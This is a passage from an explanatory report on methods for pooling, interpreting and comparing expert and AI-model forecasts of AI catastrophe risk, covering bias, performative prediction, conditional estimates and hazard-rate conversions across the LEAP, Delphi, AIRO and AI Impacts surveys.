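An organiser can use the bootstrap described earlier to show how much a pooled figure depends on who happened to be on the panel. The method is the same, except that the organiser resamples members instead of clusters of questions. For our seven members it gives these intervals:

| Pooling rule | Estimate | Bootstrap 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.2% | 0.5% to 15% |
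| Median | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.7% | 0.1% to 5% |

Because the panel has only seven members, even these wide intervals are probably too narrow. They still show the uncertainty far better than a headline of "1%", since another seven people of the same kind could easily have produced a median ten times higher or lower.

The interval measures uncertainty about what people of this kind believe, not about whether the catastrophe will happen. If the panel had 28 members with the same spread of views, the interval for the geometric mean of odds would shrink to between 0.26% and 1.9%. That would be a more precise estimate of what such people believe, but everyone on the panel might be wrong in the same way. The 2022 tournament's experts were far too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and recruiting a thousand more with the same views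 would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong figure.

The bootstrap also treats the members as a random sample, even if they are a convenience sample. If an organiser recruited through one professional network, the interval doesn't apply to people outside that network. If members worked in teams, the organiser should resample whole teams, because teammates who have talked to one another no longer give independent answers.

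### What discussion adds and what it hides

Panel members who work alone make different mistakes, which tend to cancel when the organiser pools their answers, but members who work together can share facts and catch one another's errors. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and Mellers and colleagues report that the teams were significantly more accurate in all four years. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes the gain from teamwork as modest and credits the project's advice to seek out different perspectives with limiting groupthink.

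These results come from questions that resolved within months, so teams could learn from their mistakes. A panel on AI catastrophe gets no such correction, and its members can persuade one another of something false. The table shows how this could happen in a panel of seven, using invented figures and the geometric mean of odds:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of one member | 10-fold | 5-fold |
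| Correlation between members' errors | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Typical error of the pooled estimate | 3.6-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Bootstrap 95% margin, either way | 4.1-fold | 1.6-fold |

Discussion has halved each member's typical error, but the pooled estimate is worse because the remaining errors no longer cancel. The bootstrap margin has shrunk because the members now agree, so the panel looks more confident even though its estimate is less accurate. If discussion had raised the correlation only to 0.5, the typical pooled error would have fallen slightly, to 3.4-fold. Whether discussion helps therefore depends on how much members learn from it compared with how much they copy one another.

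In 2022, Karger saw some forecasters change their estimates after another forecaster pointed out a fact they had missed. In other exchanges, an expert relied on figures from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Panel members who base their estimates on the same book will make similar errors even if they never speak to one another.

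Over the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' median was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and about eight times at the end. Karger told 80,000 Hours that this convergence was statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, but he put little weight on it. Team members had read one another's arguments, and everyone had read the same news.

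An organiser can keep most of the benefits of discussion by collecting private estimates, letting members talk, and then collecting private estimates again. Publishing both sets shows how far the panel moved. Members should also say what changed their minds, because the second set is more trustworthy if they were responding to a new fact than if they wanted to agree with the group.

Discussion can show what a disagreement is about even when it persuades nobody. In the Institute's later project with 22 people, the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The groups barely converged, although Karger estimates that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. But when the Institute asked about a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when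 AI would become dangerous, and averaging 25% and 0.1% would not have shown this.

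## How political and institutional pressures affect estimates

Even a well-recruited panel answering a well-worded question can give misleading estimates if its members don't report what they believe, as may happen on sensitive subjects. An employee of an AI company might give a low estimate of AI risk to avoid embarrassing the employer, or a high one to keep the respect of colleagues who worry about AI. Pressure can also bias what people believe. A secret ballot can reduce misreporting, but it doesn't correct a biased estimate that someone sincerely believes.

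### Blame for missed disasters and for false alarms

The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates alike, but Tetlock and Mellers (2014) observe in *Judging political judgment* that people usually blame forecasters more for missing a big event than for predicting one that never happens. For example, an analyst who failed to predict World War III would get little credit for being right about everything else.

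Blame can also push estimates down. Critics faulted American intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe a cycle in which an agency warns more readily after a missed attack and less readily after a false alarm, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

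Suppose two analysts try to identify unstable governments. One fears missing a collapse, and warns about 93% of the unstable governments but also about 50% of the stable ones. The other fears false alarms, and warns about 50% of the unstable governments and 7% of the stable ones. If the evidence follows bell curves, the two analysts are equally skilled and differ only in their thresholds for a warning. Asking for a probability instead of a warning lets the reader set the threshold, though an analyst who fears blame can still report a probability that is too high or too low.

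If analysts hedge to avoid blame, we would expect their probabilities to be too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes found this pattern in Canadian intelligence reports (*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, 2014) and again in 2,013 forecasts that were otherwise very well calibrated (*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, 2017).

This is only suggestive evidence of blame avoidance. In Policy Options, the two researchers call the underconfidence unsurprising, since it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. The later study also had to convert words such as "likely" into numbers, which could make confident analysts look cautious. Training is another possible cause, because agencies warn analysts against overconfidence and almost never against underconfidence (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security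 Intelligence*). Hedging towards 50% makes estimates of rare events too high, whatever the cause.

### Loyalty to a party or a cause

The Wall Street Journal publishes the names of the economists in its forecasting survey, so researchers can look up their political affiliations. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, found that Republican economists predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth than Democratic ones when a Republican was president. Republicans' forecasts were also less accurate under Republican presidents, which suggests at least part of the gap was wishful thinking.

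Partisanship also affects forecasts of company earnings. In *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, Duchin and Lee (2026) compared analysts who covered the same company at the same time. Those who belonged to a different party from the chief executive gave forecasts 9–10% lower, and their errors were 12–15% larger. The previous chief executive's party made no difference, and analysts became more pessimistic when a new chief executive came from the opposing party.

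These analysts probably believed their forecasts. Duchin and Lee used a language model to study how analysts responded to executives' remarks in conference calls, and found that analysts' politics affected how much weight they gave to news about the company and the wider economy. This difference in weighting can bias a forecast even if the analyst doesn't know how the chief executive votes.

Being good with numbers may not protect people from this kind of bias. An earlier draft of the partisan-bias study, by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment in which people interpreted the same data, presented either as a trial of a skin treatment or as a study of a gun ban. The most numerate people did best on the skin treatment but showed the largest partisan effect on the gun ban. The evidence is mixed, though, because other research reviewed in the draft found that analytical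 thinkers were better at spotting false news, even when it suited their politics.

These biases are small compared with the eightfold gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100. But earnings analysts can check their forecasts against company results every quarter, while people forecasting for 2100 have no such check. Loyalty could therefore have a larger effect on AI estimates, though we can't tell how large from the evidence from economists.

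### Attention, funding and fear of the consequences

A forecaster who agrees with everyone else gets little attention even when right. In one study reviewed by Kay and colleagues, the forecasters whose pay depended most on publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. The incentive to stand out can push an estimate up or down, depending on what others are saying. A forecaster can also gain a reputation by choosing which forecasts to mention. Harford's example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who heavily advertised his successes.

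Evidence about funding is less direct. *Experts' earning forecasts* reports that stock analysts' forecasts of earnings per share were still about 10% too high a month before companies announced their results. Analysts' employers profit from rising markets, but ordinary optimism would produce the same error. Kay and colleagues cite research that found the International Monetary Fund's forecasts too optimistic about countries that owe it a lot of money. The Fund may be protecting its loans, or heavily indebted countries may be more likely to suffer bad surprises.

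Budget forecasts by European governments provide better evidence that people shade a forecast when it can trigger a rule. EU rules cap budget deficits at 3% of GDP, and governments' forecasts are especially optimistic when the deficit is close to that limit. An AI company would face a similar temptation if its risk estimate determined whether it could release a model. But official forecasts are not always biased. Another study in the same review found that American states' revenue forecasts were only about 0.5% too low, with no systematic link to politics.

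Fear of causing panic is harder to detect. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) cites a study finding that the European Central Bank predicted too much inflation when inflation was below its target and too little when it was above. The bank may have feared that a high forecast would lead companies to raise prices. It may also have honestly expected its policies to bring inflation back to target.

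Some people exaggerate risks for the public's good. A forecaster interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) knew of people who used forecasts to help persuade the public to get vaccinated. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates how concern for public welfare can lead officials to exaggerate a risk as well as play it down.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

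An honest forecast can also change the event it describes and then look wrong. Tetlock and Mellers point out that if an intelligence agency had known enough to predict the attacks of 11 September, someone would have stopped them.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was hopeless because any authoritative forecast would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the 1954 reply from Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who argued that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and look for a forecast that remains correct after everyone has read it. Such a forecast exists as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

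Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the government does nothing and 2% if it acts, and that the government is more likely to act when the published estimate is higher:

| Published estimate | Chance that the government acts | Chance of catastrophe after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18.2% |
| 10.5% | 53% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 100% | 2% |

Only the middle estimate remains correct once it is public. If the government instead acted whenever the estimate exceeded 10%, and not otherwise, no public estimate would be correct, because any estimate above 10% would reduce the risk to 2% and any other estimate would leave it at 20%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a similar example, in which policymakers order social distancing only if a forecaster predicts that COVID-19 cases will probably be high.

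Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty in this situation. In the table's example, someone who publishes 10.5% expects a Brier score of 0.094, but publishing 20% gives a better expected score of 0.052 because the warning makes the outcome much easier to predict. The best-scoring forecast is therefore ten times the risk that remains after publication.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) show in *Forecasting with Feedback* that a biased forecast can be the most accurate one available when the forecaster doesn't know how strongly policymakers will react to it. Suppose inflation will be 3 points above target unless the central bank acts. The bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to cut inflation by 2 points for each point of excess inflation forecast. If the forecast is 1.5 points above target, excess inflation turns out to be either 3 or 0. The forecast is right on average,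 but it always misses by 1.5, so its average squared error is 2.25. If the forecast is 1.2, the outcome is either 3 or 0.6. This forecast is too low by 0.6 on average, but its average squared error is 1.8 because it provokes a smaller reaction. Consistent bias in official forecasts therefore doesn't prove that anyone is misreporting.

A successful warning and a false alarm can look the same afterwards. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that when a prediction market gives an outcome an 85% chance and it doesn't happen, the price may have been wrong, or it may have prompted opponents of that outcome to act. An evaluator can at least check whether anyone acted on a warning, and whether places that ignored it fared worse. If nobody acted, the forecaster can't claim that the warning prevented the disaster.

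### Estimates that depend on expected policy

An *unconditional* estimate is the chance that the event happens, allowing for whatever governments might do about it. A *conditional* estimate assumes a particular policy, or no new policy. Three invented forecasters show how much the difference matters:

| | Risk without new policy | Risk with strict policy | Chance of strict policy | Unconditional estimate |
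|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10% | 1% | 80% | 2.8% |
| Tomas | 10% | 1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Elena | 3% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |

Each total is an average of the two risks, weighted by the chance of each policy. Priya's is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. Priya and Tomas agree on both risks, but Tomas's total is more than three times Priya's because Priya expects the government to act. Priya and Elena report the same total, although Priya's estimate of the risk from AI without new policy is more than three times Elena's.

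A government deciding whether to adopt the policy needs the difference between the two conditional estimates, which is nine percentage points for Priya and two for Elena. Priya's overall estimate is only 2.8% because she expects the government to adopt the policy, so the estimate would no longer apply if the government used it to justify not acting.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, makes the same point about asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction from an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop preparing. The reader adds that AI has no clear "no mitigation" baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. Question writers can partly solve this by defining "no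 new policy" as the laws in force on a given date, with companies free to act as they choose.

Conditional estimates can also make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be very dangerous. If it does, the risk is 30% without strict policy and 10% with it. If it doesn't, the risk is 2% without the policy and 0.5% with it. Governments adopt the policy 90% of the time if AI is very dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. An honest forecaster will then give a 7.1% risk if governments adopt the policy and a 2.8% risk if they don't. The estimate is higher with the policy because governments mostly adopt it when AI is very dangerous, even though it cuts the risk by at least two-thirds in both cases. Organisers can avoid this problem by asking what the risk would be if governments adopted the policy for an unrelated reason, such as losing a court case.

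Only one half of a conditional forecast can be scored, because only one of the policies happens. Someone who wants strict rules can exaggerate the risk without them, and if the government adopts them, that estimate can never be checked against what happens.

### The argument that these probabilities should not guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and that nobody can justify the estimates of existential risk from AI. When they reissued their essay in 2026, they said these estimates had become no more rigorous in two years. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. They also do not deny that unique events can have probabilities, which Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends.

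Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in three ways. The first is induction from past cases, which is how insurers estimate the risk of car accidents. There are no similar cases for AI extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. The second is deduction from a reliable model. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The third is personal judgment, which a sceptic has reason to trust only if the forecaster has a good record.

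They then argue that a forecaster's track record can't help here. We wouldn't believe someone who predicted an alien landing just because they were good at predicting elections. Ordinary scores also reveal little about skill at very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be confident of seeing the first forecaster ahead.

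They also give two reasons to expect estimates to be too high: people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. They set aside reasons estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. They argue that governments should choose policies that help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the related criticism that a set of personal probabilities can be perfectly consistent without matching reality.

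Their calculation exaggerates how hard it is to detect overestimates, because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 140,000 questions would be enough under the log score and about 100,000 under the Brier score. Only one in a hundred of those questions would involve a true probability below 1%, so a contest with only these low-probability questions would need roughly 1,000 to 1,400. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to events whose true chance was one in a million, about 300 questions on which no event occurred would be enough to reveal the error. The objection about election forecasters and aliens is much stronger, since no number of ordinary questions can show that forecasting skill carries over to AI catastrophe.

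### Decisions, vague words and what panels can show

Defenders of numerical estimates usually argue that government decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. A government that compares costs with expected benefits and rejects the measure is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%, and declining to state a number hides that judgment.

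This reply is right about cost-benefit decisions, but it doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. A government might reject the measure because it violates people's rights or probably wouldn't work. And the fact that a decision implies a probability doesn't make anyone's estimate of that probability reliable.

Aryeh Englander raised a better objection in a comment on the site, then called AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their essay's claim that restricting AI would likely increase it. Policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high.

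Supporters of probabilities also point out that words hide disagreement. In 1951 an American intelligence report described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". According to Mandel and Tetlock, when one of its authors asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Readers could take that phrase to mean 1% or 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people turn numbers back into vague impressions anyway. That is sometimes true, but two people who give numbers can at least see whether they disagree.

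The evidence from panels mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the level of risk. Experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of debate, and the public's answers depended heavily on the wording. But panels can show what different groups believe and why they disagree, which is useful to a policymaker who would otherwise hear only from the loudest advocates. The tournament's later results don't support the essay's advice that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', since domain experts were equally accurate overall and less wrong about AI progress.

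How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose plausible estimates of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe range from 0.3% to 10%, and a measure would cut that risk by a tenth. At a cost of $1 billion, the measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, so everyone should support it, while at $500 billion the threshold is 50%, so nobody should. At $30 billion the threshold is 3%, and the decision depends on a disagreement that no panel can currently settle. Narayanan and Kapoor's search for policies that work across a range of estimates is sensible, but it requires someone to state the range.

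### Remedies when nobody will know the answer for decades

Paying for accuracy is the weakest remedy for questions about 2100. At 5% interest, a promise of $1,000 in 2100 is worth about $27 today. Holding forecasters accountable for results has the same problem. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability in a ten-month tournament, and found long-term benefits from holding people responsible for outcomes. An organiser can use both methods for related questions that resolve soon, but neither gives forecasters a direct reason to be honest about 2100. Reciprocal scoring pays sooner, but it rewards members for predicting the estimates of colleagues who may share their biases. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians from 2022 give future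 participants an easy number to copy.

Anonymity works immediately, because it removes the fear of blame from employers, colleagues and the press. It can also reveal misreporting, as the anonymous survey after the 2020 COVID-19 study did. But it can make people careless. Tetlock and Mellers note that in Tetlock's early research, overconfidence was worst in long-range forecasts by people who had strong theories and did not feel accountable. A good compromise is for the organiser to record each member's forecasts but hide the names from the public. This does not correct sincere bias, which is probably the main problem in the study of earnings analysts.

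Disclosing interests lets others look for bias without waiting for the outcome, though it doesn't by itself make anyone more honest. Researchers could study economists' partisanship only because the newspaper had published the economists' names. An AI panel could protect its members by publishing medians for groups, such as those who work for AI companies, those funded by AI safety donors and those with neither connection. A difference between the groups would show readers where to look for bias but wouldn't prove it, since people may choose an employer because of their beliefs.

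Mixing people with opposing interests helps if their biases cancel. Suppose half of a panel gives estimates three times too high and the other half three times too low. For small probabilities, the geometric mean of odds will be about right. If five of seven members are in the first group, the mean will be about 1.6 times too high. Mixing won't remove a bias that everyone shares. Organisers should also recruit from several institutions, because people with similar views tend to work at the same ones. Duchin and Lee found that analysts whose politics differed from their colleagues' were about 25% more likely to leave their firm, and that nearly 70% of those who left joined firms where most analysts shared their politics.

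Tetlock and Mellers propose *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree in advance on tests that could change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's project with 22 people who disagreed about AI suggests that this approach is better at identifying where people disagree than at bringing them to agreement.

Published reasons are the most useful remedy for long-range questions, because readers can check the facts and arguments today. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament for explaining its forecasts in detail, though they found the explanations speculative. Clever people can invent good reasons for a conclusion they already wanted, so reasons are more informative when members write them before seeing the panel's result. Organisers can publish the reasons without names. They should also ask each member what policies they expect governments to adopt, which would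 show whether people like Priya and Tomas disagree about AI or only about politics.

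## Comparing estimates across panels, teams and organisations

Two identical probabilities can describe very different risks. In 2026 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people by the end of 2030 at 0.3%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also reports a median of 0.3%, from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, but they were estimating the chance, in any one year, of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Over the 4.5 years from LEAP's survey to the end of 2030, that annual risk adds up to about 1.3%.

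It is just as easy to overestimate disagreement, because people whose estimates look far apart might roughly agree if they were asked the same question.

### Seven details to align

Before comparing two estimates, an evaluator can write down the answers to seven questions about each:

1. What has to happen (deaths, financial losses, extinction, loss of political control)?
2. How severe does it have to be?
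3. What part must AI play in causing it?
4. When does the period start and end?
5. What does the question assume about policy and AI progress?
6. Who answered?
7. Is the published figure a mean, a median or something else?

The evaluator can correct for some differences with arithmetic, such as a later deadline. For others, the evaluator can only put limits on the effect, and a few, such as who answered, usually require a new survey. It is best to adjust one detail at a time and note how far the figure moves, because one adjustment may raise it while another lowers it.

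Thresholds that mix deaths with money need particular care because the ratio between the two varies widely. One LEAP question is about an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, catastrophe started at a million deaths or $100 billion. One threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduced a set of AI-generated forecasts called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. Dividing the money by the deaths gives $2 billion per death for LEAP, $100,000 for the Delphi study and $2.2 million for AIRO. Most accidents would therefore reach LEAP's threshold through deaths, while most harms would reach the Delphi threshold through money.

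Causal wording is vaguer. LEAP's members estimated the risk of catastrophes "directly caused by AI", while AIRO's models covered those in which AI was the "proximate cause". If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, some forecasters will blame the AI and others the terrorist. An evaluator can bound the effect of this ambiguity if the same forecasters also estimated the risk from all causes. LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 4.2% chance of a catastrophe of any kind, so attributing every catastrophe to AI would only about double their estimate. The Delphi panel did not estimate the same harms from all causes, so an evaluator cannot bound its figures this way.

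The date a forecast was made matters as well as the deadline. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows forecasts by experts, Metaculus and three AI companies side by side in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The group warns readers that the forecast dates differ. One company, Mantic, generated its forecasts on 16 June, eight weeks before the Metaculus figures of 11 August.

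Assumptions about AI progress can change an estimate more than tenfold, so people could truthfully quote very different figures as the same panel's view. LEAP's experts gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. They gave a 1% chance if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

AIRO also has conditional estimates. Its models first predicted what the best AI system would score six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute would not guess whether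 AI systems now answer conditional questions better or worse than a person of average intelligence, so this factor deserves less trust than the headline estimate.

It is easy to attribute an estimate to the wrong group. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues report the experts' figure as the estimate of the tournament's forecasters.

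Organisers can also mislabel the statistic. After LEAP's launch, readers noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute had reported panellists' predictions of other people's answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. The Institute then revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*. Labelling a statistic clearly takes very little effort. Sentinel, a forecasting team, printed a range of 0.1% to 15% beside its 3.4% estimate of the chance that more than 5,000 Pakistani security personnel would die violently in Pakistan in 2026.

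### The main estimates of AI catastrophe

The table keeps the questions as close as possible to their original wording. Wave 9 of LEAP ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI. Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds between September and November 2025. Of their 272 experts, 214 completed every round, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

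In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), AI models repeat their forecasts every week. AIRO started in September 2026 with four models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation.

The research organisation AI Impacts ran the survey of AI researchers. The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those invited, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Of these, 1,321 answered the question about extinction. The last row shows the estimate by nine forecasters that The Irish Times cites.

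| Source | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, wave 9 | Experts (339 when the panel launched) | Will AI directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period? | Median 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| LEAP, wave 9 | As above | Will an AI-driven event cause "the deaths of at least 50 people or $100 billion in damages"? | Median 62% by 2050 |
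| Delphi study, 2025 | 34 to 163 experts per risk | Assuming business as usual, "how likely is each of the following levels of harm" from this risk in 2025–2030? | Mean of at least 10% for "catastrophic" in 18 of 24 risks |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | Four AI models | Will there be "a global catastrophe in which AI was the proximate cause", killing at least 10% of the population? | Median 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
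| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, no deadline |
| Forecasting team, 2023 | Nine forecasters | Will an AI catastrophe kill most of humanity? | 30.5% by 2200 |

The researchers' 5% can't be compared directly with the estimates in any other row. Their question had no deadline, and it also covered people losing control of their future, which could happen without anyone dying.

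AIRO's figures should be quoted with a date because they change. Harford reported in October 2026 that AIRO's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was below 5%, down from 6% at launch. The estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5%, so the implied risk from everything except AI had risen from about 2.5% to at least 3.5% in a few weeks. Much of that movement is probably noise. AIRO also uses the highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch's index, so the estimate can change when a new model replaces an old one, even if the risk hasn't changed.

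### Converting deadlines with hazard rates

Estimates for different dates can be put on a common footing with the *hazard rate*, the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant and the risk over T years is P, the risk over a shorter period of t years is

1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

LEAP's experts answered about 24.5 years before the end of 2050 and 4.5 years before the end of 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, their 2% by 2050 would imply 1 − 0.98^(4.5/24.5), or about 0.37%, by 2030. They gave 0.3%, so their answers fit a nearly constant rate. On the same assumption, AIRO's 6% by 2050 would imply about 1.1% by 2030, but its models gave less than half that, 0.47%, so their estimates imply that the yearly risk will rise.

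The same method gives the yearly rate within each period:

| Period | LEAP experts | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast to end of 2030 | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.06% | 0.14% |

The two sources' rates differ by a factor of 1.6 in the first period and by a factor of more than three in the second, so comparing only their 2030 forecasts would miss most of the disagreement. These rates describe the published medians rather than any one person's beliefs, because the median member for 2030 may not be the median member for 2050.

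The annual rate can fall after 2050 even if forecasters don't expect technology to become safer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI carries a 1% risk every year and a 50% chance that it carries none. Their rate for the first year is 0.5%. If 50 years pass without a catastrophe, they have reason to think the 1% risk is less likely to be the true one, and their rate falls to 0.38%, although the annual risk under each possibility is the same as before.

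Converting a risk estimate from one long period to another can produce large errors, because a single figure doesn't show how the risk is spread over time. At a constant rate, the nine forecasters' estimate of 30.5% by 2200 implies about 1.6% by 2030 and 15% by 2100. If they thought that nearly all of the danger would come this century, their figure for 2100 would be close to 30%.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rate for AI is constant. LEAP's experts think the risk by 2030 would be about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, over the previous nine months, experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Assuming a constant rate is useful for checking whether a panel's answers are consistent with each other, but an evaluator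 should use the forecasters' own figure for the date in question if they have given one.

### The panel's 0.3% and the Delphi study's 10%

The largest apparent conflict in the table is between two expert groups' forecasts for 2030. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% from "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks, both about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%.

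Most of that ratio comes from the threshold. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. They gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, and the superforecasters' answers give about 17%. The lower threshold raises LEAP's figure roughly fiftyfold and puts it within the range of the Delphi estimates for the five most severe risks, 12.8% to 21.5%.

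The two estimates match partly because the questions are worded differently. An event that did $100 billion of damage would count under both, but one that killed 50 people and did little damage would count only under LEAP's. LEAP's forecasters most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They also mentioned transport accidents, and a single airliner crash could meet LEAP's threshold. If only a third of the events they had in mind would do $100 billion of damage, LEAP's comparable estimate would be about 5% instead of 15%.

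LEAP's estimate also covers AI harms of every kind, whereas the Delphi experts rated 24 risks separately. If the 18 risks rated at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or higher. If they overlapped completely, it would be 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Combining the risks therefore widens the gap with LEAP by an unknown amount.

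Several other differences could make the Delphi figures higher than LEAP's even if the two groups had the same beliefs.

The Delphi panel assumed that governments and organisations would add no new protections against AI risks. When it assumed "pragmatic" protections instead, its estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. An expert who agreed with both estimates and thought the two scenarios equally likely would give about 17% overall. The panel received a deliberately brief description of the protections, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

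Saeri and colleagues report means, while LEAP reports medians. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was 3.2 times the median. If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%. MIT presents the means to the public under the heading "18 of 24 AI risk domains carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". This makes an average opinion sound like a measurement, although the sentence below correctly attributes the figures to the experts.

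The answer format may also have raised the figures. Experts distributed 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who had no idea and divided the points equally would give catastrophe 20%, very close to the panel's highest averages. Some experts may have had good reasons for 20%, but we can't tell from the averages how many were unsure.

The Delphi study also counted harms other than deaths or damage as catastrophes. The full scale in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* includes a total surveillance state, a global breakdown of truth and trust, and the global collapse of democracy. When a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. Political and social harms probably explain much of the panel's 18.0% for the centralisation of power and 12.8% for false information, but LEAP's question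 about 50 deaths or $100 billion does not cover them.

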